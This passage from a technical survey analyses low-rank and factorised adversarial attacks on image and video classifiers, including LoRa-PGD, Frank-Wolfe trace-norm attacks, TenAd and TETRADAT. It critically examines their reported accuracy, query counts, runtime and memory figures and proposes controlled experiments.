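where the margin is the classifier's score divided by the length of its gradient. For example, suppose a subspace captures at least 25% of the gradient on 95% of images, so that α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. If 80% of the images have margins of at most half the budget, the attacker can fool the classifier on at least 75%.

An attack restricted to a random subspace can work with very few dimensions, but it needs a larger perturbation. The paper gives an example with normally distributed inputs and a linear classifier through the origin. In 150,528 dimensions, an attack restricted to a random 388-dimensional subspace can change about 68% of the positive decisions with an l2 budget of 19.7. A typical input has length 388, so the perturbation is about a twentieth as long as the input. An attack in the full space could change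 the same share with a budget of 1.

The guarantee weakens for curved boundaries. If the gradient can change by up to θ within the budget and is always at least β long, α falls to α − θ/β. A subspace that captures 1% of the gradient's squared length has α = 0.1, so the bound gives no guarantee once θ reaches a tenth of β. This agrees with the condition of Fawzi and colleagues that smaller subspaces need flatter boundaries. In the extreme case where the other class occupies a ball and the attacker can move only along a line that misses it, no budget is large enough for the attack to succeed.

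The proofs cover two-class problems, and the only neural networks they cover are those whose hidden weights are random or stay close to their random starting values. The experiments also tested networks outside this scope. On the task of telling the digits 0 and 8 apart, PGD in random subspaces fooled a fully trained LeNet at least as often as the bound predicts. The bound also held for an adversarially trained LeNet and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

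### Why targeted attacks and robust models should suffer more

In the linear model, a restriction that makes the required perturbations f times as long has the same effect as dividing the budget by f. The attack loses the images whose distance to the boundary lies between ε/f and ε. With a budget of 0.5 and f = 1.27, it loses those between 0.39 and 0.5 away. An undefended model has few such images, since nearly all its images lie much closer to the boundary. Adversarial training pushes many images to distances near the budget, where a small loss of strength can make the attack fail.

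The results of Savostianova and colleagues at equal l2 size fit this prediction. On an undefended ImageNet model, LoRa-PGD at half of full rank reduced accuracy to 0.6%, and PGD reduced it to 0.3%. On four robust ImageNet models, accuracy was 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points higher under LoRa-PGD than under PGD. This gap seems too large for the rank limit alone to explain, because half the singular values would hold almost all the squared length if the spectrum resembled that of the face photographs. Clipping may account for some of the gap.

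Targeted attacks also start from a larger distance, and they can't switch to whichever class is easiest to reach under the restriction. Suppose class A is at distance 1 and the allowed perturbations capture 4% of the squared length of its direction, while class B is at distance 2 with 25% captured. Reaching A then takes a perturbation of length 5, and reaching B takes one of length 4. An untargeted attacker can therefore use the shorter perturbation to B, while an attacker targeting A still needs length 5. A targeted attack must also raise the target's score above every other score, which with 1,000 classes means satisfying 999 conditions with the same few free parameters.

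The extra distance a targeted attack needs may be modest for large images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on classifiers trained on the same images at several resolutions. Targeted attacks needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but the gap narrowed as the resolution rose. The attacks could change every pixel, so the experiment doesn't measure what a targeted attacker loses under a rank limit.

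Low-rank targeted attacks may be more likely to fail against robust models. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that in more robust ones, the images confidently assigned to a class vary in fewer dimensions and lie farther from other images. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, they replaced the class with an ellipsoid. Its squared distance from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rose from low to full. An attack limited to a few directions is more likely to miss a distant, thin target than a nearby one that extends in almost every direction. This argument is only a heuristic, and none of these experiments used low-rank attacks.

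*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reports that perturbations limited to low frequencies beat unrestricted ones against adversarially trained ImageNet models, even in white-box attacks, but have no advantage against undefended models. With the same budget, the best restricted perturbation can't be stronger than the best unrestricted one, so the unrestricted attacks must have failed to find the strongest perturbations available to them. A restriction can therefore strengthen an attack overall if it steers the search towards a robust model's remaining weaknesses.

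## Factorised attacks with access to gradients: memory and running time

A white-box attacker gets the gradient for every pixel from one backward pass, so searching fewer dimensions saves no queries. Factorisation could still save memory or running time. The main evidence on both comes from LoRa-PGD, which Savostianova and colleagues published in 2024.

### One round of LoRa-PGD

The attack adjusts the two factors of each colour channel, U_c and V_c, as follows:

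1. Fill the factors with starting values and scale each one to length 1.
2. Multiply the factors, scale the product to the l2 budget τ, add it to the image, and clip every value to between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model forward and backward on this image to get G_c, the gradient with respect to every pixel of channel c.
4. Convert G_c into slopes for the factors:

$$\nabla_{U_c}=G_cV_c^{\top},\qquad \nabla_{V_c}=U_c^{\top}G_c.$$

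5. Scale the slopes for each factor to length 1 and add them to that factor.
6. Do steps 2 to 5 ten times, then build the final image as in step 2.

The formulas in step 4 leave out the effect of the scaling and clipping in step 2, which backpropagation handles automatically.

Step 5 automatically slows the attack as the factors grow. An update of length 1 can completely change a factor of length 1. If the first nine updates all point the same way as the factor, it grows to length 10, and the tenth update can turn it by at most about 6 degrees. Equal-length updates also stop one factor from growing much faster than the other.

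Savostianova and colleagues tried three ways of starting the attack. The random start follows LoRA, with one factor random and the other zero, so the first round changes only the zero factor. At a rank of 10%, the resulting perturbation captures about 10% of the gradient's squared length. The transfer start computes an FGSM perturbation on an undefended model and cuts it to rank r with an SVD. The warm-up start does the same with the attacked model's own FGSM perturbation, which takes one more gradient pass.

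### Attack strength at equal l2 size

The experiments used 5,000 images per dataset, with l2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy for the random start. Ri20 and Sa20 are adversarially trained models from 2020. An image counts as robust here if the attack leaves the predicted class unchanged, whether or not that class was correct.

| Rank, share of full | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, Ri20 | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, Sa20 |
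|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 75.2% | 1.7% | 45.5% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 72.9% | 1.0% | 44.5% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 71.9% | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 43.8% |
| PGD | 1.8% | 69.8% | 0.3% | 39.9% |

A higher rank closes the gap to PGD on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and nearly closes it on the undefended ImageNet model. On the four robust CIFAR-10 models, raising the rank from 10% to 50% closes about two thirds to three quarters of the gap. On the four robust ImageNet models, it closes only 25% to 30%.

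Part of what remains comes from the search rather than the rank limit. On all four robust ImageNet models, LoRa-PGD is slightly stronger at a rank of 20% with the warm-up start than at 50% with the random start. On Sa20, for example, accuracy is 43.2% with the former and 43.8% with the latter. Every perturbation of rank 20% is also available at 50%, so the search from the random start must have missed stronger perturbations within its rank limit. The differences are only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, but they are probably not due to chance, because on the undefended models the transfer and warm-up starts are the same procedure and their results differ by at most 0.1 points.

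A second observation also suggests that rank is not the explanation. Savostianova and colleagues found that PGD perturbations have a smaller nuclear norm on robust models than on undefended ones. If the l2 sizes were equal, the perturbations for robust models must have been more concentrated in a few singular values, so a rank limit should have hurt the attack less on those models, but it hurt more. On robust models, more images need a perturbation close to the budget, so any weakness in the search makes more attacks fail.

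The obvious alternative to LoRa-PGD is to run ordinary PGD and then truncate the finished perturbation to rank r with an SVD. Savostianova and colleagues say this gives essentially the same robust accuracy, but they report no accuracies for it, and the relevant differences are only a few percentage points.

### Attack strength at equal nuclear norm

LoRa-PGD clearly beats PGD when their perturbations have the same nuclear norm. On Sa20, it lowers accuracy to 23.7% at a rank of 10% and to 29.6% at 50%, compared with 39.9% for PGD. The lowest rank is now the strongest, which reverses the order of the ranks.

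The size of the perturbations is enough to explain this, since the same nuclear-norm budget allows a larger l2 norm at lower rank. Suppose the singular values of a PGD perturbation on a 224 by 224 channel fall as 1/√i. At equal nuclear norm, a perturbation that follows the same pattern but stops at rank 22 has 2.8 times the l2 norm of the PGD perturbation, and one that stops at rank 112 has 1.4 times.

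With the same rank and model, the same attack left 45.5% accuracy at equal l2 size and 23.7% at equal nuclear norm. The intended difference between the two runs was the size of the perturbation. Savostianova and colleagues say the larger attacks are no easier to see, but they base this on looking at CIFAR-10 examples. The comparison would favour low rank only if the nuclear norm were the right measure of visibility.

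### Adding one singular-vector pair per step

The Frank-Wolfe attack, unlike LoRa-PGD, is designed for a nuclear-norm budget. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020), in *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, introduced it ("trace norm" is another name for the nuclear norm). Each round mixes the rank-1 perturbation given by the gradient's leading singular vectors, u and v, into the current one:

$$\delta_{k+1}=(1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k+\gamma_k\,\rho\,u_kv_k^{\top}.$$

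ρ is the nuclear-norm budget and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the attack moves. If γ is one half in the first two rounds, the perturbation is 0.5ρu₁v₁ᵀ after the first and 0.25ρu₁v₁ᵀ + 0.5ρu₂v₂ᵀ after the second. A weighted average of two perturbations within the budget is also within the budget, so the attack never has to project. The method sets γ from the slope along the planned move and an assumed limit on how fast the gradient changes. This limit is the only parameter to tune.

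The rank grows by at most one per round, so the number of rounds limits it, whereas LoRa-PGD fixes it in advance. Over a long run, the storage saving shrinks and can disappear. Twenty pairs for a 32 by 32 channel take 1,280 numbers, more than the 1,024 pixels they describe. A hundred pairs for a 224 by 224 channel take 44,800 numbers, compared with 50,176 pixels.

Each round takes less computation than one of nuclear-norm PGD because it avoids the full SVD. The Lanczos algorithm finds the leading pair by repeatedly multiplying the gradient matrix by vectors. The 2020 paper gives no timings for this comparison and says that computational efficiency was not its focus.

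Frank-Wolfe was also much stronger than PGD under the same nuclear-norm budget. At budgets of 1 and 3, Frank-Wolfe reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 44.3% and 3.1%, while nuclear-norm PGD reduced it only to 78.4% and 74.5%. Both attacks are allowed the same perturbations, so a gap this large suggests that PGD had used very little of its budget after 20 steps, perhaps because of a poor step size. The starting point mattered, as it did for LoRa-PGD, and a random start lowered the accuracies under Frank-Wolfe further, to 34.6% and 0.5%.

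In their 2021 follow-up, Kazemi and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 whose accuracy was 50.0% before the attack. Frank-Wolfe lowered this to 38.3% with a mean l2 norm of 1.45, and PGD lowered it to 42.1% with a mean l2 norm of 2.97. PGD again had an l-infinity budget, so comparing l2 norms favours Frank-Wolfe.

The perturbations look like blur, and the attacker can choose where it appears. A variant of the attack divides the image into rectangles and, in each round, adds a rank-1 pattern only to the rectangle whose gradient has the largest leading singular value. Controlling how the perturbations look was one of the paper's main aims.

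### Why the running time does not fall

Savostianova and colleagues timed LoRa-PGD on an Nvidia A100 processor, and the table gives their results in milliseconds per batch of 100 images. Li23 is a robust ImageNet model that takes far longer to run than the undefended ResNet-50.

| Model | PGD | LoRa-PGD, rank 10% | LoRa-PGD, rank 50% | PGD cut to rank 10% by SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 275.4 | 286.7 | 291.1 | 377.9 |
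| ImageNet, undefended | 716.6 | 727.6 | 738.1 | 3,166.9 |
| ImageNet, Li23 | 9,941.0 | 9,963.7 | 9,971.2 | 12,247.0 |

LoRa-PGD is slightly slower than PGD in every row. It runs the same forward and backward passes, because it needs all 150,528 values of G to compute the gradients for U and V, and it also has to compute matrix products. At a rank of 10%, these products add 4% to the running time on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, 1.5% on the undefended ImageNet model and 0.2% on Li23. The slower the model, the smaller the relative increase. Savostianova and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient computation limits any gain in speed.

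LoRa-PGD is faster than PGD only when PGD is followed by an SVD. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the SVDs take about 2.45 seconds per batch, more than three times as long as the attack itself. LoRa-PGD therefore saves time only for an attacker who has some other reason to want a low-rank perturbation.

Cho and colleagues protect face photographs with a method that cuts the perturbation to rank 50 at every PGD step, because the later singular components contain much of the visible noise. At the speed measured for ImageNet, ten such truncations would take about 24 seconds per 100 images, and longer for their 512 by 512 photographs. The protected photographs had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of closeness to the original) of 37.0 decibels on one dataset, compared with 32.4 for FaceShield, the method that disrupted face-swapping most. The rank limit doesn't account for all of this difference,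 because Cho and colleagues also confined the changes to 30% of the pixels.

### Storage and peak memory

A finished perturbation does take less space in factorised form. Savostianova and colleagues measured the storage for a set of CIFAR-10 perturbations:

| Format | Rank | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full perturbation | up to 32 | 12,002 KB |
| Factors, 10% | 3 | 2,254 KB |
| Factors, 20% | 6 | 4,504 KB |
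| Factors, 30% | 10 | 7,504 KB |
| Factors, 40% | 13 | 9,754 KB |
| Factors, 50% | 16 | 12,002 KB |

The ranks in the middle column follow from the listed sizes. Each unit of rank takes 192 numbers per image, and at four bytes per number, the sizes match 1,000 images at these ranks almost exactly. The paper reports 5,000 images, which would take five times as much space. The percentages saved are correct for either number of images, and the saving disappears at rank 16.

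Lower precision saves nearly as much as a rank limit of 10%. Storing each pixel change in one byte instead of four reduces 12,002 KB to about 3,000 KB, with only a small rounding error and no limit on rank. An attacker could also combine the two savings by storing the factors at lower precision.

Storage matters most to someone who wants to keep a perturbation for every training image. For ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images, full perturbations take 771 gigabytes at four bytes per value, and factors of rank 22 take 151 gigabytes. Savostianova and colleagues suggest computing perturbations in advance and storing them for adversarial training. But training changes the model, so a stored perturbation gradually becomes outdated, though it may still be a good starting point for a new attack.

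Smaller storage doesn't mean the attack needs less memory while it runs. The model takes a full-size image as input, so step 2 has to multiply the factors out. Backpropagation then returns a full-size gradient. Both full-size arrays are in memory in every round, in addition to the factors.

### Memory in adversarial training

Liu, Shi and colleagues argue that low-rank perturbations can substantially reduce the memory overhead of adversarial training. But the factor of 3 in their memory formula doesn't fit plain PGD, because it includes the two running averages kept by the Adam optimiser. The PGD update uses only the current perturbation and gradient, and the next round replaces the gradient. Without the running averages, the formula's saving shrinks to a third of its stated size.

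Even the larger figure is small compared with the memory for activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation keeps. *Memory-Efficient Integer-Only Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists 21.5 million saved activation values per image for a ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels. At four bytes each, that is 22 gigabytes for a batch of 256. *PlaneZip* (2026), a paper on compressing activations, reports a consistent figure of 11.0 gigabytes for a batch of 128.

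| ResNet-50, batch of 256, four bytes per number | Full size | Rank 22 | Saving as share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations only | 154 MB | 30 MB | 0.6% |
| With two running averages, as in the formula | 462 MB | 91 MB | 1.7% |
| Saved activations | 22,000 MB | 22,000 MB | none |

The actual reduction in peak memory may be even smaller, because memory use normally peaks when the training step updates the model's parameters. By then the attack has finished and the software can discard the attack's running averages, but it must still hold the attacked images at full size.

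Activations also grow in the two cases where Liu, Shi and colleagues expect the saving to matter most, large batches and high-resolution inputs. Doubling the batch doubles both the perturbations and the activations. Doubling the height and width of the images quadruples the perturbations and, in a convolutional network, roughly quadruples the activations. A ResNet-50 stores about 143 activation values for every input value, and neither change alters this ratio much.

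*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also shows little room for savings, in measurements on a vision transformer. It reduces the number of model parameters that adversarial training changes, rather than the size of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, activations dominated peak memory, and the method saved 0.97 gibibytes compared with ordinary adversarial training. Its time per step stayed the same because it still computed all the gradients.

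The memory that perturbations take up may matter more for small models. *MorphStrata* (2026) reports that adversarial training of time-series models took two to three times the GPU memory of ordinary training, and attributes the increase to the perturbations and gradients that the attack holds in memory. Its setup kept the perturbations of several models at once. Storing these perturbations as factors could reduce the memory they need, but would not shrink the gradients.

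### Low rank in recent adversarial training

Neither Savostianova and colleagues nor Liu, Shi and colleagues trained a model on factorised perturbations; both leave this to future work. Other 2026 papers combine low rank with adversarial training, but they don't factorise the perturbation.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained text classifiers built from language models. The attack changes the model's internal representations of the words, and its eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation. The low-rank part is the defence, which learns to correct these representations within a small subspace and whose trainable parameters number 0.0118% of the model's. To speed up the attack, they computed the perturbations on a copy of the model with 25% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed.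 This cut the computation per training step by about 20%, and both changes together cut it by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. Factorising the perturbation would not have reduced the number of passes through the model.

The name "Nuclear-Norm Adversarial Training" can also be misleading. *SORA* (2026) describes this 2021 method as penalising the nuclear norm of the difference between the model's outputs on attacked and clean images. The perturbation itself comes from a variant of FGSM and has no rank limit.

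*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* uses low rank to save running time by avoiding the input gradient. Its method builds a low-rank description of how the network responds to its input and trains against that. One pass through the MNIST training data took 12.7 seconds, about as long as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Training with the 40 steps usual for MNIST took 8.7 times as long. The method is slower than PGD training with one or two steps, and some single-step defences also need less computation.

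## Factorised attacks that only see the model's outputs

Unlike a white-box attacker, a black-box attacker has to query the model to estimate each slope, so searching over a few hundred numbers could take far fewer queries than searching over hundreds of thousands. TenAd applies this idea to video by writing the perturbation as a product of four vectors. TETRADAT, an attack on image classifiers, uses a tensor train to decide which perturbations to try.

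### How TenAd searches over four vectors

Haghjooei and Rezghi designed TenAd for attackers who see only the top label. For a clip of 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, the attack chooses a vector a for the rows, b for the columns, p for the colours and q for the frames, 243 numbers in all. It scales each vector to length 1 and builds the perturbation

$$\mathcal{E}(i,j,c,t)=\lambda\,a(i)\,b(j)\,p(c)\,q(t).$$

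Because the vectors have length 1, λ is the l2 norm of the perturbation. Let g be the smallest λ that changes the label. This is the boundary distance of Opt-attack, the 2018 method of Cheng and colleagues, restricted to rank-1 directions. One update goes like this:

1. Measure g for the current four vectors.
2. Add a small random change βu to the row vector and measure g again. The difference, divided by β and multiplied by u, is the slope estimate for the row vector.
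3. Do the same for the columns, colours and frames, changing one vector at a time.
4. Move all four vectors against their estimated slopes.

An update therefore takes five boundary searches of several queries each, and it uses only one random direction per vector. The squared cosine between the estimate and the true slope averages 1/3 for the three colour values and 1/16 for the frames, but only 1/112 for the rows and for the columns. A single update can therefore improve the colour and timing of the perturbation, but it can hardly improve the spatial pattern.

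An update could use fewer queries with the comparison from Sign-OPT, which takes one query per vector to check whether the changed direction reaches the boundary sooner. Each update would then need one full search and four single queries.

Haghjooei and Rezghi also describe a version that queries the model twice per update. It changes all 602,112 values in the clip at random, measures one slope, and uses the chain rule to convert it into slopes for the four vectors. But most of the random change lies outside the directions the vectors can reach, and this part dominates the measured slope. In the linear model, with random starting vectors, the resulting step points the right way only about 50.6% of the time.

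The starting vectors matter a great deal because random factors have no advantage over a random search of the full space. Haghjooei and Rezghi suggest taking the starting vectors from a CP or Tucker decomposition of the video. In the Tucker version, the first vector of each mode holds the video's dominant pattern, and later vectors hold finer detail.

If no brightness value is negative, all the entries of a mode's dominant vector can have the same sign. The product of four such vectors brightens or darkens the whole clip, most strongly where the video is already bright. This is similar to the uniform brightness shift that Haghjooei and Rezghi use as their example of a rank-1 perturbation.

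### The reported savings

Haghjooei and Rezghi attacked C3D, a convolutional video classifier, on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, datasets of clips showing 101 and 51 kinds of human action. They compared TenAd with three earlier attacks. VBAD perturbs the whole clip, and SVA uses reinforcement learning to choose a few key frames. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Heuristic attack, which chooses key frames and then perturbs only their most conspicuous regions.

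The comparison leaves out *QEBB*, a 2024 attack by the same two researchers, Haghjooei and Rezghi. They grouped the frames of each clip into five clusters and perturbed the most typical frame in each cluster, using the same model and datasets but no factorisation. The table adds the results for this version of QEBB to those from the TenAd paper.

| Attack | Queries, UCF-101 | Queries, HMDB-51 | Fooling rate, UCF-101 / HMDB-51 | Minutes per clip, UCF-101 / HMDB-51 |
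|---|---|---|---|---|
| TenAd | 22.5 | 22.4 | 98.1% / 99.2% | 6.8 / 6.6 |
| QEBB | 352 | 349 | 100% / 100% | 10.7 / 10.3 |
| SVA | 4,474 | 3,329 | 86.9% / 96.3% | 7.1 / 4.7 |
| Heuristic | 53,596 | 5,948 | 97.5% / 99.2% | 55.5 / 11.1 |
| VBAD | 71,481 | 68,584 | 87.0% / 95.0% | 31.7 / 32.2 |

TenAd needs 149 to about 3,200 times fewer queries than the three earlier attacks, but only 16 times fewer than QEBB. QEBB builds on the Heuristic attack and uses 94% fewer queries on HMDB-51 and 99% fewer on UCF-101, so most of the reduction was possible without a tensor format.

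### How much optimisation fits into 22 queries

To measure g near a known value, Cheng and colleagues start at the old distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until the label flips. They then halve the last interval repeatedly. Finding the interval takes at least two queries, and three halvings narrow it to about 0.1% of the distance. At five queries per search, the four changed directions of a TenAd update take 20 queries. The first search takes more because it starts at the original clip and steps outwards.

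An average of 22 queries is therefore enough for about one update. Opt-attack measures 21 boundary distances for a single slope estimate. If the count is right, TenAd barely optimises its vectors, and its results come mostly from the starting direction.

The running times cast doubt on the count of 22 queries, though. TenAd took 6.6 minutes per clip on HMDB-51, or 18 seconds per query, while the Heuristic attack took 0.11 seconds per query. At the Heuristic attack's speed, 6.6 minutes is enough for about 3,500 queries. Slower hardware or the decomposition of the video may explain part of the gap. The TenAd paper also gives no unit for its times, so the minutes here come from QEBB, which lists the same figures for the three earlier attacks. But the 22 might also be a count of something other than submissions to the model, such as updates. If so, TenAd did optimise its vectors, and the comparison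 of query counts is invalid.

### The unclear size of the perturbations

TenAd's perturbations could be 16 times smaller than the headline figures. These give the mean absolute change per value as 73.4 on HMDB-51 and 68.6 on UCF-101, apparently on the scale from 0 to 255. A second set of figures, marked with a star, are meant to average only over the frames and regions that the attack perturbs. TenAd perturbs every frame, so the two sets should agree, but the starred figures are 4.59 and 4.29, which are the headline figures divided by 16, the number of frames.

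Neither version of the figures supports describing the perturbations as imperceptible. If the plain figures are right, the average change is 29% of the brightness range, which viewers would easily notice. The plain figure may instead be a sum over the frames rather than an average, in which case the true change is under five grey levels. But the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, is also much lower in the starred version, at 0.024 on HMDB-51 compared with 0.391 in the plain one. A change of under five grey levels would hardly leave so little similarity to the original.

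Haghjooei and Rezghi list a rank of exactly 1 in every mode for TenAd, whereas VBAD's perturbations on UCF-101 have ranks of 3 for colour, 13 for time and over 100 for rows and columns. A change of 73 grey levels would push many pixels past black or white, and clipping them would raise the rank. TenAd's formulas contain no clipping, so either the reported ranks describe the perturbation before clipping, or the model received brightness values that no real video can contain.

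The earlier attacks also had a different goal. After the label changed, Wei and colleagues kept querying the model to make the perturbation smaller. On C3D, the Heuristic attack used a median of 12,940 queries to reach a mean change of 3.0 for UCF-101, and 10,616 to reach 2.4 for HMDB-51. The TenAd paper lists the same attack with mean changes of 96 and 94. The two papers may measure change on different scales, but either way, an attack that stops after 22 queries has used almost no queries to make its perturbation smaller.

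### Fooling a video model without a search

A fooling rate of 98% is easy to reach when the perturbation can be any size. Suppose C3D gives every heavily overexposed clip the same label. Brightening each clip until its label changes would then fool the model on every clip outside that class. If the classes are equally common, that is 99.0% of clips on UCF-101 and 98.0% on HMDB-51, about what TenAd achieves.

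Experiments with flickering light suggest how well a perturbation can fool a classifier through its size alone. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) adds the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and varies the offset from frame to frame. For 16 frames this takes 48 numbers, and the perturbation has a CP rank of at most 3, with one term per colour. The paper's baseline uses no optimisation and switches each offset at random between a low and a high value. The table gives the fooling rates for four video classifiers, not including C3D.

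| Largest offset, share of brightness range | Random flicker | Optimised flicker, one pattern for all videos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9–17% | 23–41% |
| 10% | 19–37% | 47–70% |
| 15% | 28–49% | 63–83% |
| 20% | 42–55% | 77–93% |

An offset of 20% is 51 grey levels, which is less than TenAd's plain figures. Random flicker of that size already fools the models on about half the videos, and TenAd can keep increasing the size until it succeeds.

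The same experiments contain the best evidence that low-rank video perturbations can be small. When Pony and colleagues had access to gradients and used a separate pattern for each video, they fooled I3D, another video classifier, every time with a mean change of 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.6 grey levels. The low rank also let them carry out the attack in a real room with a remote-controlled LED bulb, because a uniform colour offset looks like a change in lighting.

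A fixed pattern can do well on C3D itself. In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took the frame with the most motion from an unrelated video and computed which pixels in that frame most affected the internal features of their own video classifier. They added the resulting pattern to every frame of the clip under attack. This fooled C3D without any queries on 70% of UCF-101 clips and 72% of HMDB-51 clips, with an SSIM of about 0.88. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 9 grey levels. They tested only 100 clips per dataset, and attackers need a suitable classifier of their own. A method that adds search to a good starting direction should still have to beat this result at the same perturbation size.

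### An experiment that would separate start from search

Haghjooei and Rezghi say that in their experience rank 1 is enough, but they report no results for higher ranks and do not test a random rank-1 direction without optimisation. A controlled comparison would use the same video clips for every attack, limit all pixel values to the valid range and count every query to the model. It would plot the fooling rate against perturbation size after, say, 20, 200 and 2,000 queries for the following attacks.

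| Attack | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Uniform brightness shift, no updates | How often any large shift fools C3D |
| Random rank-1 direction, no updates | Whether low rank helps by itself |
| The video's leading vectors, no updates | The value of the starting direction |
| The video's leading vectors, TenAd updates | The value of optimising the factors |
| The video's leading vectors, Opt-attack updates of all 602,112 values | Whether searching over factors beats searching the full space |
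| TenAd updates with four rank-1 terms | Whether rank 1 is too strict |

We can't tell from the existing data whether TenAd's advantage comes from its factorisation or its starting direction, because TenAd differs from its competitors in starting direction, stopping rule and search space all at once. Comparing TenAd's updates with Opt-attack's from the same starting direction would settle this. If TenAd reaches smaller perturbations for the same number of queries, the factorisation explains the advantage. If neither method's updates improve much on the starting direction, the starting direction explains it.

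A targeted attack would be a harder test of TenAd. Haghjooei and Rezghi say TenAd could be extended to targeted attacks, but they tested only untargeted ones. Brightening a clip doesn't lead to the label the attacker wants, so the attack would have to rely on its updates. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on UCF-101, the targeted version of the Heuristic attack needed 13 times as many queries against C3D as the untargeted one.

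### TETRADAT: a tensor train of probabilities

Chertkov and Oseledets use the tensor train for a different purpose in TETRADAT. The attack first chooses 5,000 pixels of a photograph. To choose them, it runs the photograph through a surrogate, the older image classifier VGG-19, and computes how strongly each pixel influences the result.

With three options for each of 5,000 pixels (less saturation, no change or more brightness), there are 3⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The tensor train assigns a relative probability to every one of them. With ranks of 5, the first and last pixels take 15 numbers each and the other 4,998 take 75 each, for a total of 374,880. That is about two and a half times as many numbers as it takes to store the full perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

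The large parameter count does not mean that the attack needs as many queries. TETRADAT never measures a slope for each of the 374,880 numbers. It adjusts all of them on the attacker's own computer after each batch of queries, using PROTES, a search method that Batsheva, Chertkov and colleagues (2023), in *PROTES*, developed for general optimisation problems. Applied to an image, the loop runs as follows:

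1. Fill the tensor train with random positive numbers.
2. Draw K combinations at random, according to the current probabilities.
3. Submit the K altered images to the model and record how far each one lowers the score of the correct class.
4. Keep the k combinations that lower it most.
5. Take a few gradient steps on the tensor train to raise the logarithm of the probabilities of these k combinations. This step uses no queries.
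6. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

If eight of the ten best images brighten a certain pixel, step 5 makes brightening that pixel more likely in the next round. After enough rounds, a few good combinations should have nearly all the probability. With a budget of 10,000 queries and 100 images per round, the attack gets 100 rounds.

Listing all the combinations in step 2 would be impossible, but the tensor train lets the attack choose one pixel at a time. To get the probability of each of the first pixel's three options, the attack adds up the probabilities of all combinations of the other 4,999 pixels. In a tensor train, this sum equals a product of small matrices, one for each of those other pixels and each the sum of that pixel's three matrices, combined with the first pixel's matrix for the option. The attack draws an option for the first pixel, then computes the probabilities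 for the second pixel given that choice, and so on. By the complexity formula of Batsheva and colleagues, one complete draw takes on the order of 200,000 elementary operations, far fewer than a pass through a modern image classifier.

Once PROTES finds a combination that changes the label, TETRADAT halves the amplitude of the pixel changes and searches again. So the attack starts with large changes, which are likely to succeed, and uses the remaining queries to make them less visible.

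### What the tensor train contributes

PROTES uses less of the information from its queries than a gradient estimator, in which every score affects the result. *Tensor Network Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* (2024) compares it with GEO, a related method that trains on a growing bank of earlier samples. PROTES trains only on the best samples from the latest round and uses scores only to rank samples. Batsheva and colleagues relate this to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely in proportion to their reward. In PROTES, the reward is in effect 1 for the k best samples and 0 for the rest.

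Batsheva and colleagues tested PROTES on 20 optimisation problems with up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and it found the best solution in 19, with the same settings throughout. None of the problems was an adversarial attack. Researchers still use PROTES for problems with yes-or-no variables, as in *Higher-Order vs. Quadratic Binary Optimization* (2026). But TETRADAT's search is much larger, with 5,000 three-way choices, so good results on the smaller problems don't guarantee an efficient attack.

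Chertkov and Oseledets report that TETRADAT outperformed three popular baselines on five ImageNet models, and a later version of their paper covers seven models. They allowed the attack up to 10,000 queries per image but give no average query counts, so it is unclear how many it needed. A limit of 10,000 is generous for a score-based attack, since Square Attack needs only about 200 queries on average against Inception-v3, although Square Attack is allowed to change every pixel.

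The surrogate probably accounts for part of TETRADAT's success. It narrows the search to 5,000 pixels, a tenth of the image, which allows two queries per pixel instead of one for every five pixels. Experiments by Godfrey and colleagues with random pixel subsets suggest that even a random choice might work fairly well. Running TETRADAT on 5,000 random pixels would show how much the surrogate adds.

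Setting all the ranks to 1 would test whether the tensor train helps. Each pixel would then have its own three probabilities, independent of the other pixels, and the attack would store 15,000 numbers. This is enough in the linear model, where each pixel adds its own amount to the loss and the best option for one doesn't depend on the others. Higher ranks can help only if the attacked model responds to combinations of pixels in a way that the linear model doesn't capture. If rank 5 did no better than rank 1, TETRADAT's success would come from repeated sampling and selection, not from the tensor format.

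### Language models and hyperspectral images

Discrete search also suits text, where an attacker has to replace whole words or characters and can't make a small numerical change. Chertkov and Oseledets's group published an attack on machine translation in 2023. Recent label-only attacks on images have also moved towards discrete choices. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift to the difficulty of estimating a continuous gradient in high dimensions, especially under an l-infinity budget. TenAd, whose updates follow Opt-attack, still relies on such estimates.

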